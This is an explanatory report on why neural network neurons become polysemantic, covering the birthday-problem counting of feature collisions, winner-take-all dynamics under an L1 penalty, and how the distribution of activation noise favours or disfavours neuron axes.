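# How random initialisation and noise shape which features share a neuron

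## Neurons, features and the places where chance enters training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training program sets the weights to random values, then feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Interpretability researchers study how such networks work internally, often starting by asking which property of the input activates each individual unit, or neuron. Many neurons respond to several properties with no obvious connection. Chance may be part of the reason, because random numbers at the start of training and during it influence which properties end up on the same neuron. This report examines how much chance matters compared with the data and the size of the network.

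### Neurons, features and mixed neurons

A neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. This is often the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, write a layer as *h* = ReLU(*Wx*), where *x* is the list of inputs, *h* is the list of neuron outputs and *W* is a table of weights with one row per neuron. In their simplified setting each entry of *x* is one feature, so each column of *W* records how strongly that feature drives every neuron. A neuron whose row is (0.8, 0.7, 0) is mixed, because it outputs 0.8 when only the first feature is present, 0.7 when only the second is, and zero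 when only the third is.

"Feature" is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own. Under the first, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". The second would exclude a real regularity in protein folding that no chemist has noticed yet. Elhage and colleagues wrote with the third in mind and acknowledged that it is slightly circular. It also fits a little awkwardly with the role of chance, because the more often chance puts two features in the same neuron despite spare neurons, the larger a network must be to count as "sufficiently large". For most experiments, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, such as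 "contains a dog".

A neuron that responds to two or more unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It was first described in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about generating pictures that excite a chosen neuron by starting from random noise and adjusting the image step by step to raise the neuron's output. A single picture may show only one of the things the neuron responds to, so the article used several, generated together with a penalty for resembling each other. For this neuron, unit 55 of layer mixed4e, the pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. The article warned that the penalty can force irrelevant details into the pictures, but it also showed real photographs that activate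 the neuron. It concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units of meaning in a network.

Just over two years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argued that it was not detecting a subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because the generated pictures contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Later work has reopened that question. They also explained that such neurons are a nuisance because, if one with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

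Language models have polysemantic neurons too. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) show a neuron in GPT2-Medium that reacts to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's output. This gives only a rough sense of how common polysemantic neurons are, because an explanation can also fail when the explainer is poor or when the neuron has one meaning that is hard to put into words.

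All of these cases rest on someone's judgement that the features are unrelated. Scherlis and colleagues point out that no judgement is needed when the features are independent random variables that don't interact in the process that generates the data. A neuron that combines such features is certainly polysemantic. Neuroscientists have a comparable term for brain cells, "mixed selectivity", which *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* defines as a neuron's capacity to encode a combination of internal and external variables.

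### When it makes sense to ask what shares a neuron

For each input, the outputs of a layer's neurons are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature corresponds to a direction in that space. Two features share a neuron when both of their directions have a sizeable component along that neuron's axis, so which features share a neuron depends on how the axes are oriented.

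*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features and two neurons. At first, each feature has its own axis, and each neuron outputs the value of its own feature, *f*₁ or *f*₂. After the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron outputs (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2 and the other (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2.

| Features present | Outputs before rotation | Outputs after rotation |
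| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the first | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Only the second | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

After the rotation each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons look polysemantic. But no information is lost. Dividing the sum of the two outputs by √2 recovers *f*₁, and dividing their difference by √2 recovers *f*₂. The two feature directions are still at right angles, so Shi and colleagues don't count the rotated layout as superposition, which is the storage of features along overlapping directions.

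Whether the rotation matters depends on what the network does next. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, called a word embedding, and multiplies it directly by further weights. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying the embedding by any invertible matrix *M* and the following weights by *M*⁻¹ leaves what the network computes unchanged. The embedding's axes are therefore arbitrary, and so is any list of the features that share an axis.

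Passing the rotated outputs through a ReLU changes this. When both features have the value 1, the outputs are (0, 1.41) and the ReLU leaves them unchanged. When the first feature is absent and the second has the value 2, the outputs are (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 1.41). The rest of the network therefore receives the same values for both inputs, whereas on the original axes they would have stayed at (1, 1) and (0, 2). Because the ReLU acts on each axis separately, the axes differ from all other directions. Such axes form a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for them.

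Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible linear changes before a ReLU can be undone by a matching linear change after it. The only such changes are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. To test this, they trained small image classifiers, applied either one of these changes or a random rotation to one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The rotation reduced accuracy much more. In an experiment more directly relevant to interpretation, they counted how many units in an image network matched concepts that humans recognise, then rotated the axes and counted again. Where the layer had no activation function, rotation didn't lower the count, as one would expect if the axes were not special.

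The training objective can also privilege the axes. The toy network in *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, has no nonlinear function on its hidden layer, but its training includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden outputs. In the two-neuron example, the penalty for one active feature is 1 before the rotation and 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 after it, so the penalty favours the unrotated layout. According to the discussion beneath the report, without the penalty, rotating the hidden space would change nothing and only the angles between feature directions would matter. A privileged basis gives features a reason to line up with neurons, but they often don't, and the sharing that results has different possible causes.

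### Where the random numbers go

A training program takes its random numbers from a generator that starts from a single number, the seed. Each seed produces its own repeatable sequence of numbers. Networks "trained from different seeds" usually differ in both their starting weights and the random batches of data they receive, as they do in the work of Godfrey and colleagues.

The starting weights, or initialisation, have to be random because neurons in a layer that all began with the same incoming and outgoing weights would receive the same update at every step and stay identical. With random weights, some neuron will happen to correlate very slightly with a useful feature, and training can amplify that correlation. The particular values are left to chance, but the designer chooses the distribution they are drawn from, often a bell curve centred on zero, and its scale, meaning the typical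 size of a weight. In the toy network of *Incidental polysemanticity*, the scale shrinks as the layer gets wider, so that each feature's weight vector starts out at roughly the same length whatever the width. A distribution that occasionally produces very large weights ties some features firmly to single neurons from the start.

Chance also enters through the data. The program usually shuffles the examples, divides them into small batches and computes each update from one batch. Each update therefore equals the full-dataset update plus a deviation, called gradient noise, that depends on which examples fell into the batch. For examples drawn independently, this noise averages out to zero, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. The order of the data also matters, because each update starts from where the previous one stopped. A network trained on many examples of cars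 early on follows a different path from one trained on them late.

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives a reason why gradient noise might affect sharing in particular. Suppose two features each occur independently in 1% of inputs. About one input in 50 contains exactly one of them, and one in 10,000 contains both. If sharing a neuron does harm only on inputs that contain both features, then only those rare inputs push training to separate them, and gradient noise may overwhelm that effect. The essay argues that this could happen but does not demonstrate it in a real model.

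Designers also add noise on purpose, either by adding small random values to the inputs or by disturbing the hidden neurons directly, which is called activation noise. Dropout, the best-known form of activation noise, sets the outputs of a new random selection of neurons to zero at each training step. "Neural noise", a phrase from the abstract of *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, here means noise on activations, not random weights or random batches. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists dropout among the hypothesised causes of polysemantic neurons. Since dropout may zero any neuron's output at any step, it is safer to spread each feature over several neurons, and each neuron then carries part of several features.

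Dropout also shows that noise can have an effect that doesn't depend on the seed. A new seed changes which outputs dropout deletes, but every run with the same dropout rate is under the same pressure to spread features out.

### Three candidate causes of sharing

Some features may have to share a neuron because the layer has fewer neurons than the network has useful features, which is the explanation Elhage and colleagues developed. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes that chance may also tie two unrelated features to the same neuron at the start, and that training may then strengthen the tie even though there are neurons to spare. A third possibility is that the features are related, for example because they tend to occur together, so it makes sense for one neuron to represent both.

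Real relations between the inputs that activate a neuron are easy to miss. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) draws attention to inputs that share a word form. The same string of letters triggers a neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks, even though the neuron seems to mix two concepts. Image collections can also contain traces of particular cameras or editing software that link pictures no human would group. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* raises the point about cameras but expresses doubt that hidden correlations explain the most obvious cases of polysemanticity in language models.

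The causes can act together, and *What Causes Polysemanticity?* proposes chance as a cause in addition to the shortage of neurons. Bereska and Gavves also list a rotated layout, like the one in the table above, as a separate hypothesis. That seems better treated as a description of how the features are arranged, since it doesn't explain why they are arranged that way.

### Why neuron 17 has no counterpart

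Anyone who wants to know what chance decided will train the same network from several seeds and compare the neurons. The numbering of the neurons is no help in doing so. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the output of a hidden layer as a sum with one term per neuron,

Σⱼ **a**ⱼ σ(**w**ⱼ · **x** + *b*ⱼ),

where **w**ⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron *j*, *b*ⱼ is a constant, σ is the activation function and **a**ⱼ holds the outgoing weights. If neurons 17 and 402 trade places and take all their weights with them, the sum has the same terms in a different order, and the network computes the same function. This is permutation symmetry. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

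In the usual setup, all the neurons in such a layer also draw their starting weights from the same distribution, so nothing distinguishes neuron 17 from neuron 402 before the draw. The number of the neuron a feature ends up on is therefore pure chance and of no interest, but renumbering the neurons can't change which features share one. If "cat" and "car" share neuron 17 in one run and neuron 402 in the next, both runs group them the same way. The runs really differ if the two features share a neuron in one run but sit on separate neurons in the other.

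Networks trained from different seeds seem to differ by more than the numbering of their neurons. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another from a different seed, and allowed only reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons at the join. At most layers this lowered accuracy by less than about 10%, so much of the difference between the networks was a matter of order and scale. But a join that could mix neurons freely performed clearly better, so some of what was on single neurons in one network was spread over combinations of neurons in the other. Godfrey and colleagues tentatively mention polysemantic neurons as one possible reason.

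## Theory: how random starting weights put two features on one neuron

The comparison of image classifiers by Godfrey and colleagues doesn't explain how a random draw of weights could put two unrelated features on one neuron while other neurons go unused. Victor Lecomte, Kushal Thaman, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues worked out one way this can happen. Their model, presented in *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023) and a workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), is simple enough to analyse largely on paper. Its features are equally common, equally important and unrelated to one another, so nothing in the data favours one grouping of features over another.

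### The model

The network is an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its input at its output. It has *n* inputs, *m* hidden neurons and *n* outputs, with *m* ≥ *n*, so there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. There are *n* training examples. Example *i*, written **e**ᵢ, has a 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else. Each example therefore contains exactly one feature.

A single table of weights, *W*, connects the layers in both directions. Row *W*ᵢ is the encoding of feature *i* and holds one weight for each hidden neuron. When the input is **e**ᵢ, the hidden neurons output the numbers in *W*ᵢ, so *W*ᵢₖ is what neuron *k* outputs when feature *i* is present. The output layer uses the same weights again (hence "tied weights") and then applies a ReLU:

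output = ReLU(*WW*ᵀ**x**)

The hidden layer is linear, and neither layer adds a constant. For the input **e**ᵢ, output *j* equals ReLU(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ). The dot product *W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ multiplies the two encodings neuron by neuron and adds up the products. It is positive when the encodings point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point away from each other. Output *i* is ‖*W*ᵢ‖², the squared length of the encoding. For a perfect reconstruction, every encoding must have length 1 and no two encodings may have a positive dot product.

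One way to meet both conditions is to give each feature its own neuron, but two features can also share one. Suppose "dog" has weight 1 and "aeroplane" has weight −1 on neuron *k*, and both have zero weight everywhere else. Neuron *k* then outputs 1 for a dog and −1 for an aeroplane. The dot product of the two encodings is −1, which the output ReLU turns into 0, so a dog never produces a false "aeroplane", or vice versa. A perfect layout of this kind can have any mixture of neurons carrying zero, one or two features.

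The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, adds the L1 penalty to the reconstruction errors:

*L* = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)² + λ‖*W*ᵢ‖₁ ]

The first term is the error on the feature that is present, and the second is the error on all the absent features. In the third, ‖*W*ᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the encoding, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dog and aeroplane each have a single weight of size 1 whether or not they share a neuron, so all three terms are the same for both layouts. Which layout training reaches depends on the starting weights.

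Training changes each encoding in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

d*W*ᵢ/d*t* = (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)*W*ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)*W*ⱼ − λ sign(*W*ᵢ)

*t* is training time, roughly the number of training steps. Strictly, the first two terms should each have a factor of 4, but omitting it only rescales λ and *t*. *Incidental polysemanticity* treats the three terms as separate forces. *Feature benefit* lengthens the encoding until its length is 1. *Interference* pushes the encoding away from any other that points in a similar direction. *Regularisation*, which comes from the L1 penalty, pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same strength, λ, regardless of the weight's size.

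The starting weights are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*m*. The feature benefit for a typical weight is also of order 1/√*m* at the start, so λ has to be smaller than this. Otherwise the penalty would drive all the weights to zero before the network learned anything.

### How one neuron comes to carry a feature

Consider a single encoding without interference from the others. Feature benefit increases the absolute value of a weight at a rate of (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)|*W*ᵢₖ|, which is proportional to the weight, while regularisation reduces it at the constant rate λ. The two cancel when the weight has the size

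θ = λ/(1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)

and the net rate of change for any non-zero weight is

d|*W*ᵢₖ|/d*t* = (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)(|*W*ᵢₖ| − θ).

Weights above the threshold θ grow and weights below it shrink. For example, suppose a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three neurons, and λ is 0.1. The squared length of its encoding is 0.77, so the threshold is 0.1/0.23, or about 0.43. At first the two larger weights grow and the smallest shrinks. But their growth lengthens the encoding, which raises the threshold. By the time the squared length reaches 0.81, the threshold is 0.53, and the middle weight, now about 0.51, has started to shrink too. Only the first weight survives, and it settles at about 0.95.

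The threshold always catches up with all but one of the weights. The squared length of the encoding changes slowly, because it soon settles near the value at which feature benefit and regularisation balance for the encoding as a whole. At that point (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)‖*W*ᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖*W*ᵢ‖₁, and substituting this into the formula for θ gives

θ ≈ ‖*W*ᵢ‖²/‖*W*ᵢ‖₁.

This is an average of the surviving weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more. Unless all the surviving weights are equal, at least one is below the average and shrinking to zero. Once it reaches zero, the average rises and the next weight falls below it.

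A smaller weight also cannot overtake a larger one, because by the formula above, the gap between any two surviving weights grows at a rate proportional to the gap itself. The neuron that happened to have the largest starting weight for a feature, positive or negative, therefore ends up representing that feature alone. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a winner-take-all dynamic.

The same equations predict how long it takes. If *m*′ weights of similar size survive and their squares add up to about 1, each has a size of about 1/√*m*′ and ‖*W*ᵢ‖₁ is about √*m*′. The sum of absolute values therefore tracks the number of survivors. Adding up the rates of change of all the surviving weights gives, approximately,

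d‖*W*ᵢ‖₁/d*t* ≈ −λ*r*‖*W*ᵢ‖₁²,

where *r* measures how unequal the surviving weights are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). For the absolute values of draws from a bell curve centred on zero, *r* is about 0.57. If *r* stays at roughly that order of magnitude, the solution has three phases. The sum stays near √*m* until *t* is about 1/(λ√*m*), then falls in proportion to 1/(λ*t*), and levels off at about 1 when *t* reaches about 1/λ. The team proved this course up to constant factors, under what it describes as reasonable assumptions about the initial distribution.

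They also simulated it for one encoding with 100,000 weights and λ = 0.00001. The code, which Lecomte shared online under the username vlecomte, advances time in steps of 0.5, deletes each weight when it reaches zero and stops when only one is left. It plots the results against the formula ‖*W*ᵢ‖₁ = 1/(1/√*m* + λ*t*), which sets the unknown constants to 1, and uses the square of this for the number of survivors. The formula gives these values:

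| Training time | Predicted sum of absolute weights | Predicted surviving weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 240 | 57,700 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 5,770 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 94 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 1 |

About 94% of the weights should disappear in the first 1% of the time, and the last 94 weights should disappear over the final 90%. The total time depends on λ and hardly at all on the layer's width.

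### When the same neuron leads for two features

The other encodings go through the same process at the same time, and they all affect one another through interference. The team argues informally that this interference is weak when the layer is much wider than the number of features. At the start, the encodings point in random directions, so the dot product of any two is small, of the order of 1/√*m*, and equally likely to be positive or negative. The total interference on one encoding, measured along that encoding, is of the order of *n*/*m*, while the feature benefit doesn't shrink as the layer gets wider. When *m* is close to *n*, the two forces are of the same order, so the argument is less reliable.

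Early interference also fades quickly. Two encodings with a positive dot product push each other apart, and this push alone shrinks the dot product at a rate of ‖*W*ᵢ‖² + ‖*W*ⱼ‖² times its current value. With lengths close to 1, the dot product halves in about 0.35 units of training time. In the simulation above, the number of surviving weights takes more than 100 units to halve.

Interference becomes important again once two encodings have lost most of their weights and share only one neuron, *k*. Their dot product is then *W*ᵢₖ*W*ⱼₖ, and the outcome depends on the signs of these two weights.

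If the two weights have opposite signs, their product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The features then don't interfere, and each weight keeps growing as it would without the other feature. The team calls this a benign collision.

If the two weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false output for the other. In this case, called a malign collision, the gradient pushes both weights toward zero. The push on *W*ᵢₖ has strength |*W*ᵢₖ|*W*ⱼₖ², and the push on *W*ⱼₖ has strength *W*ᵢₖ²|*W*ⱼₖ|. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, that is 0.096 on the larger weight and 0.144 on the smaller, so the smaller weight starts closer to zero and also shrinks faster. One of the two soon reaches zero, or occasionally both do. A feature that loses its weight on this neuron has to rely on one of its other weights.

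So two features should end up sharing a neuron when their largest weights are on the same neuron and have opposite signs. It is less certain that these are also the weights that started largest. Without interference, the order of a feature's weights can't change, but with interference, a malign collision can eliminate the largest one. The largest weight also starts only slightly ahead. Among 1,024 random starting weights, it is typically three to four standard deviations from zero, and the second largest is on average less than a tenth smaller. *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that it has no confident theory of how the three forces act together, and lists the probability that the largest starting weight stays largest as an open question. It suggests starting with the case of a very weak penalty, in which interference would remove all the positive dot products long before the encodings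 became sparse.

### Counting the shared neurons

Before training, each feature is equally likely to have its largest weight on any of the *m* neurons. The probability that any two features have their largest weights on the same neuron is therefore 1/*m*. The *n* features form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of such collisions is *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*m*), or about *n*²/(2*m*).

This is the birthday problem, with features as the people and neurons as the days of the year. Collisions are surprisingly common because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. With 256 features there are 32,640 pairs. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, four for every feature, about 32 of those pairs share a neuron.

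Half of the collisions involve weights of opposite signs, which leaves about *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic neurons at the end of training, or 16 in this case. The number varies with the starting weights, typically between about 12 and 20. Which features share a neuron is even less predictable. A given pair has a 1/(2*m*) chance of sharing one, here 1 in 2,048. If someone trained the network again from a new seed, there would be less than a 1% chance that any of the 16 or so original pairs reappeared.

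To test the formula, the team trained the full model, interference included, with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/*m*, as predicted, and the factor of 1/4 was, in their words, "fairly accurate". Nearly all of the weights' original variety had gone, too. In a reply to a reader, they reported that every weight in these experiments ended at either 0 or close to 1 or −1. The formula gives the following values over the range they tested:

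| Hidden neurons | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons | Features that share a neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 50% |
| 512 | 64 | 32 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 2,048 | 16 | 8 | 6% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 3% |

It's a little surprising that the formula works at the narrow end, where there are as many features as neurons. It ignores the fact that three or more features often start on the same neuron there, and that many features lose their first neuron in a malign collision and end up on another. But there is another way to derive it. Each neuron has one place for a feature with a positive weight and one for a feature with a negative weight, and each place can hold only one feature. If *n* features end up in random places out of the 2*m*, the expected number of neurons with both places full is *n*(*n* − 1)/(2(2*m* − 1)). For 256 features and 256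 neurons this is 63.9, close to the 64 in the table.

The totals are good evidence that features land on neurons by chance in this model, and that pairs with opposite signs survive. They can't show whether each feature stays on the neuron that had its largest starting weight, because any process that scatters features at random over the free places would produce the same totals. To confirm that the largest starting weight decides the outcome, one would have to record which neuron has that weight for each feature and compare it with the neuron that carries the feature at the end.

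### Why extra neurons are a costly cure

Even the narrowest network in this model has as many neurons as features, so features don't need to share, yet a quarter of its neurons are still polysemantic. Doubling the width only halves the number of shared neurons. The expected number falls to one when *m* reaches *n*²/4, which is 16,384 neurons for 256 features and 25 million for 10,000. *Incidental polysemanticity* therefore concludes that widening the network is an unrealistic way to get rid of this kind of sharing. It suggests changing the course of training instead, for example by duplicating a shared neuron so that its two features can separate.

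The conclusion is right if the goal is to remove every shared neuron, but giving most features their own neuron is easier. The fraction of features that share a neuron is about *n*/(2*m*), so in a layer with ten neurons per feature, only about 5% of features share.

The need for a width of order *n*² also depends on how the model matches features with neurons. Its penalty leaves each *feature* with one neuron, but two features can end up with the same one. In a different two-layer model, analysed in *Feature Purification* (2020), training leaves certain *neurons* with one feature each. If a neuron starts out sufficiently better aligned with one feature than with the others, its alignment with that feature outgrows the rest. With *d* features, slightly more than *d* neurons (*d* to the power 1.001) are enough for every feature to have at least one such neuron. Several neurons can still end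 up with the same feature by chance, but this harms interpretability much less than several features sharing a neuron.

A third calculation, in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* by Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), gives an even larger number. They analysed the training of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. They prove that if the autoencoder has many more than *n*³ randomly initialised neurons, every feature has a neuron aligned with that feature alone from the start. This width is sufficient but may not be necessary. In their experiments, networks with only a few times as many neurons as features recovered the features. They explain that the proof treats the neurons as evolving independently, whereas in practice a neuron that has learned a feature keeps others from converging on it.

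Counting how many pairs of features start on the same neuron can greatly overstate the width a network needs to keep features apart, because interactions during training may separate many of these pairs. In the model of *Incidental polysemanticity*, they separate the half whose weights on the shared neuron have the same sign. The opposite-sign pairs stay together because the output ReLU removes the only force that could separate them.

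### What the L1 penalty contributes

A reader of the original report questioned whether the penalty was needed. The reader argued that two features that never appear together can share a neuron without raising the loss, whether or not there is a penalty, so removing the penalty should produce even more polysemanticity, with every neuron responding to many features.

Lecomte agreed that, without the penalty, every neuron would have some weight for every feature, but said the neuron axes would no longer be special. In the best solutions, the encodings would only need to be at least 90 degrees apart, and Lecomte wasn't sure that this should count as polysemantic. The reader accepted the point.

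Relying on the penalty is reasonable in a demonstration, but it makes the result harder to apply to ordinary networks. *Incidental polysemanticity* notes that training doesn't often use L1 penalties and that they aren't the main reason neuron axes matter in modern networks. Activation functions and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, are more common reasons, but the team didn't know whether either produces the same winner-take-all dynamic. The workshop version adds noise on the neurons as a second cause of incidental polysemanticity.

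In other models, a stronger penalty can reduce polysemanticity. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compared networks with different amounts of L1 regularisation on their activations and found that too little led to more polysemantic solutions, while too much harmed performance on the task. A network without the penalty, but with negative constants added to its neurons' inputs at the start of training, was about as monosemantic as the best penalised one and performed at least as well. Both results are compatible with Lecomte's model, where the penalty also removes the many small weights that each neuron has for unrelated features. A stronger penalty doesn't remove the remaining collisions in that model, because the penalty on two features is the same whether or not they share a neuron.

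A more serious limitation is that the hidden layer has no activation function. Sharing does no harm in this model because one feature makes the neuron's output positive and the other makes it negative. A hidden ReLU would turn the negative output into zero and erase the second feature. This arrangement therefore can't survive in a network with ReLU neurons, and sharing there would have to be harmless for another reason. The team proposes that if two features never occur in the same context, the rest of the network could use the context to work out which one a neuron is responding to. In their review of the theory, Shi and colleagues describe the mechanism as established in stylised settings and note that polysemantic responses alone don't show what caused the mixing.

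### Features that occur together

The same reader also objected that no training input contains two features, and this objection is harder to dismiss. If "dog" and "aeroplane" appeared in one picture, their outputs of 1 and −1 on the shared neuron would cancel, and the network would output neither. The reader predicted that if each feature appeared independently with a reasonably high probability, polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero if the probabilities were high enough and training long enough.

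Lecomte accepted that the result depends on this assumption but considered it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, and expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time. The reader suggested varying how often features occur together and measuring how the number of polysemantic neurons changes, and they agreed that this experiment was worth doing.

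When two features share a neuron, errors occur only on inputs that contain both. Such inputs are very uncommon when the features are rare and independent, so sharing adds very little error overall. Shi and colleagues give a related result for two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, whereas any linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each.

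Longer training may also help less than the reader expected. Suppose the two features have already settled on one neuron with weights of 1 and −1. To move to an unused neuron, the second feature must first acquire a small weight there, of size *b*. This raises the L1 penalty in proportion to *b*, but reduces the error on inputs with both features only in proportion to *b*². When *b* is small, the penalty outweighs the benefit and the new weight shrinks back to zero. If training proceeds in small, smooth steps, the two features therefore stay on the same neuron. Co-occurrence would have to act earlier, while the encodings are still spread over many neurons and an overlap with opposite signs can lead a feature to settle on a different neuron. This could well happen for common features. The effect would be weak for rare ones, so Lecomte's expectation seems plausible for them, though the original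 experiments don't test it.

Features that often occur together are sometimes better merged than separated. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) describes this effect in sparse autoencoders that must reconstruct their input accurately under a limit on how much information their active entries can convey. The features needn't be correlated. Two independent features that are each present in 90% of inputs occur together in 81% of them, which is enough to make a merged entry useful. Because this kind of merger is a response to the data, it should recur whatever the random seed. Collisions like those in Lecomte's model, by contrast, would be most likely to last between features that rarely occur together.

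## Theory and experiment: noise added to inputs and activations

Lecomte's autoencoder needs the L1 penalty to make the neuron axes special. Noise on the hidden neurons can also make them special, and *What Causes Polysemanticity?* names it as the other cause of features sharing a neuron. Yet Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training with noise might help remove polysemantic neurons. Rylan Schaeffer worked on both projects. The effect of noise depends heavily on its distribution and on where it enters the network.

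### Noise on the hidden neurons

Here the autoencoder has no penalty, and each training step adds an independent random number ξₖ to the output of every hidden neuron *k*. These numbers come from one distribution with mean zero and variance σ². An output unit with weight vector **w** then receives its usual signal plus the noise Σₖ *w*ₖξₖ, which has variance σ²‖**w**‖². This variance depends only on the length of **w**, so moving a feature onto fewer neurons doesn't reduce it.

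With Gaussian noise, nothing else about the sum depends on the number of neurons either. Independent Gaussian values of equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so rotating all the encodings together does not change the expected loss. The neuron axes are therefore as arbitrary as in a network with neither noise nor penalty.

Other distributions can single out the axes. The difference appears in the fourth moment of the summed noise, which is the average of its fourth power:

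E[(Σₖ *w*ₖξₖ)⁴] = 3σ⁴‖**w**‖⁴ + κσ⁴ Σₖ *w*ₖ⁴

Here κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian, which scores zero. Noise that is always either +σ or −σ scores −2, the lowest possible value. The last sum depends on how the weights are spread. For a vector of length 1, it equals 1 when all the weight is on one neuron and 1/*q* when *q* neurons share it equally. The fourth moments, in units of σ⁴, are then:

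| Neurons sharing the weight | Two-valued noise (κ = −2) | Uniform noise (κ = −1.2) | Gaussian noise (κ = 0) | Laplace noise (κ = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 3.0 | 3.03 |

Two-valued noise on a single neuron always has the same size, σ. If two neurons share the weight, their noise cancels half the time and has size 1.41σ the other half. With a hundred neurons, the total noise is close to Gaussian and is occasionally very large. Sharing the weight has the opposite effect on heavy-tailed noise, because averaging over many neurons reduces the rare extreme values.

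The fourth power affects the squared-error loss because the output layer has a ReLU. If the output layer were linear, only the variance of the noise would matter. Suppose the encodings of "dog" and "aeroplane" point slightly away from each other, with a dot product of −0.1, and σ is 0.2. When the input is a dog, the aeroplane output is ReLU(−0.1 + noise). If the aeroplane encoding is almost entirely on one neuron, two-valued noise produces a false output of 0.1 half the time, for an average squared error of 0.005. If the encoding covers many neurons, occasional large sums of noise raise the average squared error to 0.0084.

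For every negative dot product, noise of constant size gives the smallest error of any symmetric noise with the same variance. At a dot product of zero, the shape of the noise doesn't affect the error, and at positive values the ranking reverses. In the example, a dot product of +0.1 gives an error of 0.045 for the concentrated encoding and 0.042 for the spread one. But interference pushes encodings with positive dot products apart, so the negative case should matter more as training goes on.

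The effect is weak at first. With 1,024 random starting weights, the fourth moment under two-valued noise is about 2.994, close to the Gaussian value of 3. The effect strengthens as the weights become uneven, because the slope of *w*ₖ⁴ grows with the cube of the weight, so a weight twice as large gets eight times the push. This should favour whichever neuron started with the largest weight for a feature, much as the L1 penalty does. Two features whose largest weights start on the same neuron can then both concentrate there. Shi and colleagues accordingly describe the noise as preserving an arrangement that the initialisation produced.

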